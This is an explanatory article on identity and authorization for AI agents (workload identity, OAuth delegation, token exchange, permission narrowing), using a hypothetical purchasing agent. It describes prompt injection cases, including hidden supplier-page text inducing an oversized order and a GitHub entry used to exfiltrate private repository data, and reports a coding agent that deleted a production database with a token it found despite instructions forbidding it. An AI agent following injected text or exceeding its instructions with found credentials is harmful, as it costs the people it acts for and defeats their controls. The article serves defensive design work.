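# Should AI agents be classed as software workloads or as delegated actors?

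## What are the ways to class an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching a catalogue or calling a payment service, until a task is done. Companies now let AI agents read customer records, change program code and place orders. The computer systems that receive these requests must identify who is acting before they respond. Engineers built most such systems for people and for programs whose every step a developer had written in advance, and an AI agent fits neither description well. Organisations therefore class it variously as running software, as an account that software uses, as an extension of its user, or as an actor whose authority comes from an identifiable person. Classing it as a legal person has so far only been proposed.

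The choice affects what investigators find in the records after a mistake, and whom they then turn to for an explanation or for money.

### How an AI agent differs from a fixed program

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body behind many of the internet's technical standards), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent's work as a loop. A user or another system supplies a request. The agent's code sends the language model the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model's output selects a tool, and the code calls that tool and sends the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model or the code reaches a stopping condition.

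What comes back from outside therefore helps determine an agent's next action. A conventional program also takes in outside data, but its developer has fixed what it can do with them. Kalyanasundaram argues in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a position paper from the software company WSO2, that a traditional program performs one function that an auditor can check, while an AI agent under a single identity may attempt very different things from one run to the next. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs even from identical inputs.

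AI agents also differ from conventional software in the instructions they receive. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, observes that a button click or a submitted form clearly records what the user wanted. An AI agent may instead have to infer both its task and the limits of its authority from a forwarded email thread or a photographed invoice.

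### A purchase that goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, Dana asks her employer's purchasing AI agent to buy 50 headsets at 60 euros each, with a limit of 3,000 euros. The agent visits suppliers' websites, and hidden text on one supplier's page leads it to order 500 headsets for 30,000 euros.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that makes an email-monitoring agent download malicious software. Researchers have also demonstrated the attack on real products. Kalyanasundaram reports that in May 2025 they used a malicious entry on the code-sharing site GitHub to make an AI assistant copy data out of its user's private repositories. They exploited the assistant's excessive access rather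 than a coding flaw.

If Dana's limit exists only as words in her request, the language model receives it as just more text, alongside the supplier's page, and no other system checks the total. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes the related point that permission to reach a payments system doesn't determine which payments the AI agent may make. An AI agent's access can exceed what its instructions allow, with serious consequences. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, according to Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026). The agent's standing instructions forbade destructive actions without approval, but it had come across an access token with enough permissions to delete everything, and the database accepted the command.

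### Identity, credentials and permissions

Identification gives a person or program a distinct name within a system. Authentication checks that whoever uses the name has a right to it, and authorization determines what they may do. If Dana's employer has set up its purchasing AI agent carefully, the agent has its own name in the company directory, proves its right to that name to the ordering system, and receives permission for only some orders.

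The proof is a credential, such as a password, cryptographic key or certificate. After authentication, an authorization server can issue an access token, a short digital record of what its holder may do and often for whom. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing such tokens, lets Dana give an application limited access without sharing her password.

Many AI agents use a cruder credential, an API key, which is a fixed string of characters that gives anyone who holds it access to a service. In *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US government's standards institute, Fisher and Galluzzo object that such a key does not prove who is calling and usually gives access to the whole service. Developers also tend to leave these keys in configuration files and logs, where others can find them. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for AI agents, meaning a common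 design that engineers should avoid.

When an AI agent works for someone, South separates authenticating the software (is this really the company's purchasing AI agent?) from authenticating the person (is this really Dana, and did she mean to grant this permission?). A system can do one without the other, and much of the disagreement over classification is about which of the two a system performs and records.

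Neither check predicts behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential verifying what an AI agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The order for 500 headsets would arrive with the same valid credentials as an order for 50.

### Two meanings of "agent" and "principal"

Computer security and law use the words "principal" and "agent" differently. A security principal is any identity, human or not, that a computer system can authenticate and grant permissions to. In the law of agency, a legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the legal principal.

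*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, shows how easily legal and technical terms can be confused. It describes a server, A, that calls another service on behalf of a user, B. It calls both A and B "principals" and adds that "in a sense, A is an agent for B". A lawyer would call only B the principal, and would want to know whether A is the kind of thing that can be a legal agent at all. The standard works without answering that question.

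The same confusion can arise in the headset order, because "principal" means different things in security and in law. Dana and the purchasing AI agent can both be security principals in the company's systems. In law, the company is likely the legal principal, and Dana, an employee who buys on its behalf, may well be its legal agent. The software's place in that relationship is disputed. Technical writers who want AI agents to be principals are usually asking for a directory entry, and some say so outright. The security blog Unmitigated Risk compares an AI agent to a consultant with discretion over how to reach a goal, but it limits the claim to "principal modeling" and disclaims any argument about legal personhood.

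### Five classifications

| Classification | Who appears to have acted | Where the permissions come from | Who would be expected to answer for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own session (impersonation) | The user alone | The user's own permissions, often all of them | The user |
| Service account | The account, which several programs may share | Standing permissions that a developer or administrator gave the account | The team that runs the account, if anyone recorded which team that is |
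| Workload | A particular piece of running software | Rules that the operator attaches to the software's identity | The organisation that operates the software |
| Delegated actor | The AI agent, on behalf of a named person or organisation | A grant from that person or organisation, no wider than their own permissions | Whoever granted the authority, and the AI agent's recorded owner |
| Legal person | The AI agent, in its own name | Rights that the law would give it | The AI agent itself, out of assets the law would let it own |

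The last column gives the expectation for each arrangement, though a court may decide otherwise. The bottom row has no working example: Otsuka and colleagues list "no legal personhood" among the basic differences between AI agents and people.

In the headset case, if the AI agent impersonated Dana, the record would show that Dana ordered 500 headsets. If it used a service account, the record would show the account's name. If it were classed as a workload, the record would identify the purchasing software itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a nearly identical example, in which a procurement AI agent has its own cryptographic identity that stays valid for minutes. If the agent were classed as a delegated actor, the record would name both the agent and Dana.

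The rows overlap more than the table suggests. Otsuka and colleagues treat workload identity, which establishes which piece of software is running, as different in kind from delegated identity, which establishes what someone has authorised that software to do for them. A workload can still carry a delegated grant. Kasselman and colleagues combine the two. Their draft has a chapter titled "Agents are workloads", and the same chapter requires a user to delegate authority to any AI agent that acts on the user's behalf, and requires audit records to preserve the user's identity. So for identity engineers, the choice between workload and delegated actor is mostly about whether the workload record is enough on its own.

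*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes recent research as converging on delegated authority as the central element of an AI agent's identity. Companies may be slower to adopt this approach. South expects their most likely near-term pattern to be an "enhanced service account", in which the AI agent has an ordinary workload identity with extra details such as the model's name and version. South also calls an identity derived from the user's own session foundational for AI agents that act directly for a user.

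One AI agent can also move between rows. Kalyanasundaram distinguishes autonomous operation, in which an AI agent uses its own permissions, from delegated access, in which it uses a user's authority. The purchasing AI agent might reorder printer paper every Monday without a request from anyone and buy headsets for Dana on Tuesday. A single permanent label would misdescribe one of those purchases, which is a reason to classify each act as well as the software.

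### What the existing models leave out

Kalyanasundaram argues that companies reach for identity models they already have, and that each lacks something an autonomous program needs. The paper sets four requirements:

- Independent accountability: a traceable identity tied to a liable owner.
- Granular permission boundaries: authority that can be narrower than that of the person who launched the AI agent.
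- Lifecycle governance: the ability to create, suspend and revoke the AI agent without disrupting its users.
- Delegation transparency: systems further along can see both who delegated and who is acting.

An AI agent inside the user's session does badly on nearly all of these. Its actions look like the user's in every log, and it holds the user's full permissions however small the task. The definitions that Jones and colleagues give allow impersonation with limits on scope and time, even a single use, so a company can reduce the excess permissions and still use impersonation. But these limits don't resolve the confusion over who acted, because a system that receives an impersonation token is by definition dealing with the user, as far as it can tell.

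Service accounts separate the AI agent from the user, but they were meant for stable connections between machines. According to Kalyanasundaram, they typically have no designated owner, no expiry date and no link to a responsible party. Auth0 adds that broad service accounts were tolerable partly because fixed code limited what they did in practice. An AI agent has the same broad permissions without that limit.

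Kalyanasundaram is less critical of workload identity, which is short-lived and relies on attestation (a check on the software and its environment before it receives an identity). Workload identity is better at identifying a service than at showing whom the service acts for and with what consent, and the remedy is to add a delegation record. The paper also covers a model that the table omits, the browser plugin, which often has broad permissions and no identity of its own, so administrators cannot list or revoke it through their identity system.

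The weaker identity models are more common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat AI agents as independent identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys and others let them inherit people's credentials.

WSO2 and Auth0 both sell identity software, and Kalyanasundaram offers an argument without an experiment. However, the diagnosis does not depend on the vendors, because Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST also want each AI agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. The harder objection is that Dana's AI agent could meet all four requirements and still order 500 headsets, if its permission covered "office equipment" and named no amount. The requirement for granular boundaries helps only when somebody turns the 3,000 euros into a rule that the ordering system enforces.

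### Three separate questions

The reasons for classing an AI agent differ between identity systems, regulation and private law. The operator of an identity system needs to know which name to record and which permissions to apply. A regulator needs to know who owes a duty. The EU AI Act places duties on the provider, which supplies an AI system under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses one under its own authority. In private law, the first question is attribution, or whether an act of software counts as the act of a particular person or organisation. The next is who is bound or who pays.

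Even the identity question remains open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asked industry how to identify AI agents, how to handle authority exercised "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie agents' actions back to a human authorisation. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's programme entry for a NIST talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026, the project's status was still "Soliciting Comments" on its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI").

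How one field classes an AI agent does not settle how the others should. Kalyanasundaram proposes that every company record a "liable owner" for each AI agent. An investigator could use that entry to find the right person to contact, but no court has to treat it as proof of liability. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an AI agent exceeds its mandate, and that no jurisdiction has a liability framework made for autonomous AI agents. Such disputes therefore fall under the ordinary law of contract and negligence, which courts apply to all kinds of software.

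Even if the employer's systems completely and accurately record the headset order as an act of the purchasing AI agent on behalf of Dana, the supplier can still demand 30,000 euros, and the employer can still reply that text on the supplier's own page caused the order. Regardless of that dispute, a regulator could ask who at the company was supposed to be monitoring the agent.

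## How does a system treat an AI agent as a workload?

A workload is a running piece of software, such as a container or a serverless function, that a system identifies by what it is and where it runs. Companies already run many workloads, and engineers have built tools that let one workload prove its identity to another without anyone typing a password. Classing Dana's purchasing AI agent as a workload means managing it with those tools.

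*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, explains in detail how to treat an AI agent as a workload. It defines an agent as "a workload that iteratively interacts with a Large Language Model (LLM)" and with outside tools, services and resources. The definition stipulates the classification without defending it, but Kasselman gave reasons at a June 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to the minutes, *WIMSE Interim* (2026), he argued that AI is software, that its novelty is partly an illusion, and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols when they could start from existing ones.

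### The draft's authors and status

The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Most of these companies sell security, identity or cloud services that a customer could use to follow the draft's advice, so they have an interest in the claim that existing tools are enough.

Four authors posted the first version as an individual submission on 2 March 2026. Authors from OpenAI and Okta joined in later versions, but the identity model changed little. In the March version, Kasselman and colleagues gave attestation its own layer and compared it to the identity checks people go through when they open an account. In June, they made the attestation checks part of issuing credentials and called them "posture assessment", which means evaluating any signals about the software and its surroundings. They also added a section on the agent's "mission", a task in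 ordinary language that has to be translated into specific permissions. The 6 July version added a rule that keeps credentials away from the language model.

That was the last version under the original name. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's name for the whole arrangement. Adoption commits the group to working on the text, but the document is still a draft, not a standard.

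### From trust domain to expiry

The employer starts with a trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls and policies. Each workload in the domain has an identifier in the form of a URI, a structured string that resembles a web address. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one WIMSE identifier for each AI agent. It may be a SPIFFE ID, from the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, a widely deployed scheme that fits the WIMSE model. The purchasing AI agent's identifier might be:

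`spiffe://employer.example/procurement/purchasing-agent`

The first part of the identifier names the trust domain, and the rest names the workload. It names neither Dana nor the language model. The identifier must stay the same for as long as the workload identity exists, because permissions and audit records refer to it. In the draft *Workload Authorization Grant*, Anthropic engineer Carleton (2026) therefore prefers an opaque ending such as `agent/7f3d9a2e`, which lets a team rename its AI agent without changing the identifier. Carleton also forbids receiving services from inferring permissions from the string.

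Any program could present this string, so the workload also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a draft from Huawei, describe how a server issues one:

1. The AI agent sends a public key to a local intermediary, the identity proxy, along with a signature that only the holder of the matching private key could have made.
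2. The proxy collects evidence about the agent from the operating system and hardware, and forwards it with the request to an identity server.
3. The server checks the evidence and issues the credential.
4. The proxy passes the credential to the agent.

The second and third steps are attestation. The evidence may include measurements of the software's integrity, its origin, the machine it runs on, or just an operator's assertion. Kasselman and colleagues let each operator choose the evidence, and suggest using several independent signals where the risk is higher. The result of attestation can determine whether the server issues a credential, which identifier goes into it and how long it lasts. Because operators can choose different evidence, two AI agents with similar identifiers may have passed very different checks.

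The credential is usually an X.509 certificate, the type that secure websites use, or a Workload Identity Token, which is a signed record that binds the key to the identifier. The credential must have an explicit expiry time.

When the purchasing AI agent calls the ordering system, it has to prove that it holds the private key. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove possession of their keys when they set up an encrypted connection. But many companies put gateways between services. A gateway ends one connection and opens another, so the ordering system may see only the gateway's certificate. The agent can instead sign each request. A WIMSE proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. A thief who copies the identity token from a log cannot produce this proof without the private key. The thief could still resend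 a complete signed message, so receivers check the expiry time and the unique number. The draft also permits one SPIFFE format, the JWT-SVID, that doesn't require proof of a key and relies on a short lifetime for protection.

Before the credential expires, the system replaces it automatically and can repeat the attestation checks. To retire an AI agent, the operator stops renewing its credential, but access does not end immediately. In Carleton's design, the platform hosting the agent signs a statement of the agent's identity, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The statement in the sample is valid for five minutes. If the access token lasted an hour, a retired purchasing agent could keep placing orders for up to 65 minutes.

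### API keys and the language model

Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys because anyone with a copy can use them, and because they typically last a long time and are hard to replace. In the PocketOS deletion, the coding agent could not have used the token it found if the database had also required proof of a private key that the agent did not hold.

The July rule goes further and denies the language model access to the AI agent's own credentials and to any that its tools need. Yaron Sheffer, who works on other WIMSE documents, had asked for this in a June review, which *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (Bu, 2026) quotes in full. Sheffer considers the model the part of an AI agent most vulnerable to prompt injection, and warns that a malicious prompt could make it leak or misuse credentials. Engineers can follow the rule because the agent's code already makes the tool calls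 and can add the credentials itself.

The rule protects the key but doesn't control what the AI agent does with it. Hidden text on a supplier's page can still make the model request 500 headsets, and the code will sign that request like any other. Bu suggests putting the credentials behind a separate component that accepts only narrow requests from the model and can reject them under its own policy. That component could enforce Dana's spending limit.

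### How this differs from a service account

With an older service account, an administrator typically creates the account and copies its password or key into a program's configuration. *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, a post by DataRobot, which sells AI software, points out that AI agents that share an account look identical, and that revoking access for one revokes it for all.

| | Shared service account | Workload identity |
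|---|---|---|
| What the name refers to | An account that several programs may use | A piece of software in a trust domain |
| Proof | A secret that works for anyone who has a copy | Usually a private key, with a certificate or token |
| Check on the software | Usually none | Attestation before issue, and often at renewal |
| Lifetime | Until someone changes the secret | A fixed expiry time, with automatic renewal |
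| Cutting off one program | Changing the secret affects every program that uses it | The issuer stops renewing that workload's credential |
| Responsible owner | Often missing | Missing unless the operator adds one |

The last row shows a gap that newer technology alone does not close. A WIMSE identifier refers to software. Operators may add other details to the credential, but Kasselman and colleagues do not require them to include an owner. A company still has to assign someone to each AI agent.

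Carleton gives a practical reason why agents still share credentials. On platforms that host AI agents, employees create an agent for each channel, code repository or pipeline, but they usually have no authority to set up credentials in the services it will use. In practice the whole installation ends up sharing one credential, so the receiving service cannot tell which agent did what. Carleton proposes that an administrator approve the hosting platform once, after which the platform vouches for each agent, including any new to the receiving service. The proposal is exploratory, with many sections still blank, and does not represent Anthropic's position.

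### The case for the workload classification

Lombardo, an AWS engineer who co-wrote the draft, gives the fullest defence in *Assembly Required*. He argues that the identity profession has spent about two decades building tools for authentication and delegation, and that new proposals for AI agents were reinventing even the concept of a workload identity. He thinks the standards exist and engineers mainly need to put them together.

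Automatic credential renewal is an especially strong argument for treating AI agents as workloads. According to Lombardo, most instances of AI agents run for seconds or minutes, far too briefly for an administrator to manage their passwords. A separate identifier for each agent also gives the company an inventory of what it runs, which a set of shared keys cannot provide. But someone has to maintain that inventory. Carleton makes it optional for a platform to list its agents in the customer's directory, and a receiving service may have no record of an agent until the agent requests access.

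Lombardo points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' workloads connect to their platforms without static API keys, and regards this as evidence that real systems are adopting the draft's model. It does show that large providers accept workload credentials for connections between a customer's software and their own platforms, but the purchasing AI agent also has to reach suppliers and other outside services. Carleton writes that the same technique has not been applied between agent platforms and the online business services that agents use, which would be a harder test of the draft.

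The claim that AI agents need no new protocols also needs some qualification. The draft defines none, but Lombardo lists four further proposals that have come out of the work, including one for obtaining a person's approval partway through a task and another for sharing security alerts about workloads. Sheffer supports the project but told the June meeting that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". In his review, he asks the authors to explain when a workload credential is enough on its own. He suggests it should be enough for calls within one trust domain that involve no delegation, with OAuth added when a system has to convey someone else's authority.

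Lombardo writes that AI agents differ from ordinary workloads: they choose their tools while running, routinely cross trust domains, start and stop rapidly, and are valuable targets. He treats these as differences in risk, and would give agents the same kind of identity as other workloads, with tighter permissions and monitoring. His critics doubt that this kind of identity is always available.

That doubt came up when the authors asked the working group to adopt the draft in July. In the IETF's *WIMSE IETF 126 Meeting Notes*, one participant asks whether "agent" and "workload" could be kept separate, and another opposes adoption at that stage because the draft conflates definitions. A third doubts that all agents are workloads and asks whether software with only a client ID and a secret would count as a workload. The chairs had enough support to plan a call for adoption, although two of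 the supporters in the notes, Campbell and Steele, were co-authors.

### Replicas and sub-agents

The working group's definition of a workload allows several copies to share one identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software executing for a specific purpose, "potentially comprising one or more running instances". If the employer runs three copies of the purchasing AI agent, all three may use the same identifier.

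For a payroll program this rarely matters, because the copies run the same code and are meant to be interchangeable. Copies of an AI agent also run the same code, but each has read different material. Perhaps only one of the three has opened the supplier's page with the hidden text. The identifier on the order would show that the purchasing AI agent placed it, but not which copy did, and revoking the identity would stop all three.

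Engineers can give each copy its own identifier. The IETF's OAuth group discussed this in June 2026, and its notes on agent identity include the question "Can we collapse this to WIMSE identities and be done?" The notes also mention a proposal for an instance identifier separate from the identifier of its class. Carleton gives every hosted AI agent an identifier, which is enough to tell agents apart when they have separate contexts and configurations. The platform then has to decide what counts as one agent, and it may base that decision more on the customer's channels and projects than on where one running program ends and another begins.

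Sub-agents are harder to treat as workloads. The purchasing AI agent might start one sub-agent to compare prices and another to place the order, both inside the same program. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the "orchestrator", the AI agent that started them. Every request then appears to the receiving service to come from the orchestrator. Two of the draft's authors questioned whether this had to happen. Lombardo asked how anyone could share a credential that requires proof of possessing a key, and Aaron Parecki suggested that existing OAuth techniques could prevent the sharing.

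Their objection holds when the sub-agent runs somewhere else, because it would need a copy of the orchestrator's private key. But a sub-agent inside the same program can have the shared code sign its requests without copying the key. The ordering system would then receive a valid proof that doesn't show which sub-agent made the decision. Developers could run each sub-agent in its own container with its own credential, but this would require more infrastructure for a sub-agent that may exist for only a few seconds.

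### What attestation leaves out

Attestation can show that the purchasing AI agent runs the approved code on an approved machine. In Kasselman and colleagues' diagram, the language model is a separate component that the workload calls, often over a network. A check on the workload may therefore not cover the model, and the model could change without affecting the workload's measurements. Ni and Liu refer to a proposed evidence format that would narrow this gap by including an AI agent's integrity and the origin of its training.

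Attestation also cannot detect the supplier's hidden text, because the text reaches the AI agent after the server has issued the credential and leaves the approved code unchanged. A renewal check would miss the text too, unless the operator included signals about the agent's behaviour.

The identity model is also weaker when the employer does not run the software. Sheffer's review describes it as a good fit for workloads that an organisation builds, manages and attests itself, but a much poorer one for AI agents that it buys or rents. The customer may be unable to inspect the vendor's machines, place credentials on them or control when an identity ends. In Carleton's design, the customer trusts the vendor's signature instead, and the design does not cover attestation of the running agent. The customer therefore gets a distinct name for each rented agent but must take the vendor's word about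 the code it runs.

Sheffer also objected that the draft covered issuing and renewing credentials but not removing them. He asked how long a registry should keep an identifier, since an investigator may need to look it up long after the AI agent is gone. The July version still lists only initial issue and renewal. Carleton notes that there is also not yet a signal to notify an authorization server when an identifier has been permanently retired.

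### When agent identity reduces to workload identity

DataRobot proposes three conditions under which an AI agent needs no identity beyond that of its workload:

- One AI agent corresponds to exactly one workload.
- An authoritative registry records which AI agents exist and what they are.
- The identity survives restarts and pauses, so that the AI agent that comes back is provably the one that stopped.

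If Dana's employer runs one purchasing AI agent in one container, lists it in a registry and gives it the same identifier after every restart, the workload's identity is enough to tell the agent apart from everything else. It would not be enough if three replicas shared the identifier or a sub-agent ran inside the same program, because the identifier would then cover more than one agent. The same is true if each restart produces a new identifier that nobody links to the old one.

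When a condition fails, DataRobot recommends giving the AI agent its own identity in addition to the workload's. It cites two products that do this. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID adds a special type of principal to an existing directory, and AWS's Bedrock AgentCore keeps an AI agent's identity stable while the workloads beneath it start and stop. Both operate within a single trust domain, where one system can monitor every step. DataRobot says the conditions often fail but gives no figures, so they are more useful as a test for a company's own AI agents than as evidence of how most agents run.

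The test also clarifies the disagreement over Kasselman and colleagues' draft. They require each AI agent to have exactly one stable identifier, so operators have to create much of the situation in which the two identities coincide. An operator could still meet the requirement by assigning the identifier to an agent that moves between containers. The identifier would then use WIMSE's formats and keys but no longer refer to one particular piece of running software.

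### Adding an owner to the credential

Ni and Liu accept most of the same model, including short-lived credentials, attestation and an identity separate from those of users and devices. Their main addition is a "dual-identity credential", which contains the identifiers and public keys of both the AI agent and its owner. In their example, a campus network can identify an AI agent but not the person it represents, so it treats the agent as a guest. If the credential also identifies Alice in research and development as the owner, the network can admit the agent to her department's section.

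The owner can approve the credential by signing the agent's request in advance, acting as a gateway that inspects each request, or answering a challenge from the identity server. A compromised AI agent might persuade a person to sign a harmful request, a compromised gateway could approve any agent it oversees, and an attacker might intercept the server's challenge. Ni and Liu define "owner" broadly enough to include a hardware device or an automated policy engine, so an owner's signature does not guarantee that a person approved the request. Their proposal is an individual draft from February 2026, and its security section is still empty.

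This design would fill the empty owner row for service accounts and basic workload credentials. But it records the owner when the server issues the credential, and an AI agent may use that credential for many people's requests. If the purchasing AI agent serves forty employees, its credential could name the procurement department, but a record of the request would have to show that Dana asked for 50 headsets.

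## How does a system record that an AI agent acts for someone else?

An access token can show which employee asked an AI agent to place a particular order, which a workload credential cannot do. The authorization server issues a token for the request that identifies both the employee and the agent, and the ordering system checks both identities before it accepts the order. Most of this process uses OAuth 2.0, a standard much older than language-model agents. Companies already use it when an employee lets a calendar app read her email.

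### From Dana's approval to the order

For a person who delegates authority to an AI agent, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorization code grant. Dana's purchase would go through these steps:

1. The purchasing AI agent sends Dana's browser to her employer's authorization server, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Dana logs in to that server, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
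3. The server passes a one-time code to the AI agent through the browser.
4. The AI agent contacts the server directly, presents the code and authenticates as itself, using its workload credential.
5. The server issues an access token that identifies both Dana and the AI agent.
6. The AI agent sends the token to the ordering system with the order, and the ordering system decides whether to accept it.

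Dana never gives the AI agent her password. Someone who intercepted the code in the third step could not exchange it for a token without the agent's private key.

In Kasselman and colleagues' draft, the workload and delegated-actor classifications are layers of one design, as the fourth step shows. The workload credential only proves which software is making the request; permission to buy headsets comes from Dana's approval. Without the credential, any program with a copied secret could pose as the purchasing AI agent. The delegation lets the ordering system record that Dana asked for the order, as well as which software placed it.

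The delegation layer is optional. When the AI agent reorders printer paper on Monday without being asked, it can skip the first three steps, authenticate with its workload credential and receive a token for its own permissions. This is the client credentials grant in OAuth.

### A token for the headset order

The token in the fifth step is often a JSON Web Token, a short signed record made up of named fields called claims. A shortened version for Dana's order might contain:

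```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "spiffe://employer.example/procurement/purchasing-agent",
  "aud": "https://procurement.employer.example",
  "scope": "catalogue.read orders.create",
  "exp": 1796724300
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server. The subject (`sub`) is Dana, whose authority the AI agent is using, and the client (`client_id`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the company's procurement service, which includes the ordering system, and no other service should accept the token. The scope limits the token to reading the catalogue and creating orders. The token expires at 10:05 UTC on 8 December 2026, recorded as seconds since the start of 1970.

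The ordering system first checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. Kasselman and colleagues require it to then decide on access using the identifiers of both the user and the AI agent, along with the token's other claims. It might reject the request because Dana has no purchasing rights, or because the company doesn't let this AI agent buy electronics. Some authorization servers issue a random string instead of a readable token, so the ordering system has to query the server to find out what the string stands for.

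An impersonation token for the same order could look almost identical:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "procurement-web-portal",
  "aud": "https://procurement.employer.example",
  "scope": "catalogue.read orders.create",
  "exp": 1796724300
}
```

The client is now the web portal that Dana uses when she shops for herself, and no claim refers to the AI agent. Because the ordering system cannot detect that an AI agent is involved, it cannot apply a rule about AI agents to this request.

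Even an accurate `client_id` may not identify a particular AI agent. It identifies a piece of software known to the authorization server, and a company could run many agents inside one chat application with a single client identifier. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers discussed this problem at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, where the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session. She writes that they have not always distinguished clearly between the identity of a piece of software and that of a single running instance.

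### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the purchasing AI agent starts a sub-agent to compare prices and gives it its own workload credential. The sub-agent needs to read the catalogue for Dana, but not to place orders. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones and colleagues, lets the sub-agent exchange the first token for a narrower one.

The request to the authorization server contains two tokens. The subject token identifies the person whose authority is in use, and the actor token identifies the software that wants to use it. Here the first is the token above, and the second proves the sub-agent's identity. The server checks both and might return:

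```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "spiffe://employer.example/procurement/price-checker",
  "aud": "https://procurement.employer.example",
  "scope": "catalogue.read",
  "exp": 1796724120,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://employer.example/procurement/price-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://employer.example/procurement/purchasing-agent"
    }
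  }
}
```

Dana is still the subject. The `act` claim, short for "actor", identifies the price-checking sub-agent as the software now acting for her. A second `act` claim nested inside it identifies the purchasing agent, which held the authority before. Each further delegation wraps the existing `act` claims in a new one.

The new token expires three minutes earlier and no longer allows orders. If the price checker reads the supplier's page with the hidden text, the procurement service would reject any order the price checker tried to place. The price checker could still tell the purchasing AI agent that Dana needs 500 headsets, but the attacker would then have to deceive a second AI agent, which is harder but not impossible.

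The standard limits what the `act` claim can do. A receiving service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. If the company has banned the purchasing AI agent from part of the catalogue, the authorization server has to enforce the ban during the exchange, because the catalogue service should not use the inner claim naming the agent to decide access. Under the standard, whether the new token grants less access than the old one also depends on the server's policy.

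The same exchange can produce an impersonation token, typically when the request has no actor token. A company that uses token exchange may therefore have complete records of its AI agents' involvement or none, depending on how its engineers configured the server.

### The narrowing rule

Fisher and Galluzzo, in their post for NIST, want authority to shrink as one party delegates it to the next, which security engineers call attenuation. The rule can be written as an intersection:

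effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "what all of these have in common". The AI agent may do something only if Dana may do it, the company lets this AI agent do it and the task calls for it. With some invented limits, the headset order works out as follows:

| Action | Dana | Purchasing AI agent | This task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
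| Read the catalogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place an order | Up to 5,000 euros | Up to 10,000 euros | Headsets, up to 3,000 euros | Headsets, up to 3,000 euros |
| Approve travel claims | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read other departments' invoices | No | Yes | No | No |

Each set of permissions guards against a different problem. Dana's permissions stop her from using the AI agent to read invoices that she couldn't open herself. The agent's permissions stop an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection from doing everything Dana can do, such as approving travel claims. The task's permissions limit the agent to this purchase.

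Companies most often leave out the task's permissions, because nobody has written them down in a form a computer can check. With only the first two sets, the limit would be Dana's 5,000 euros. The ordering system would still reject an order for 500 headsets costing 30,000 euros in total, but an attacker who knew the limit would ask for 80 headsets costing 4,800 euros, and the system would accept that order.

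The calculation is also split between systems. The authorization server has a record of which permissions the AI agent requested and Dana approved, while the ordering system may be the only place that stores her spending limit. If the engineers on each side assume that the other side checks the amount, nobody will check it. When the agent reorders paper on its own authority on Monday, the formula no longer includes the user's set, so the company has to rely on the other two.

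The rule applies to one request at a time, so it does not cover what an AI agent learns by combining answers. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether the user may see the combined result. Dana might be allowed to see each supplier's price but not a summary that reveals her employer's negotiating position.

### Coarse scopes, forwarded tokens and passwords

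The sample token has a weakness of its own. The scope `orders.create` allows orders but doesn't mention headsets or 3,000 euros, so the task's limit is missing from the record that the ordering system reads. Fisher and Galluzzo write that concern over such coarse scopes led engineers to create Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces a short label with a structured description. Dana's token could then include:

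```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "item": "headset",
  "max_quantity": 50,
  "max_total_eur": 3000
}]
```

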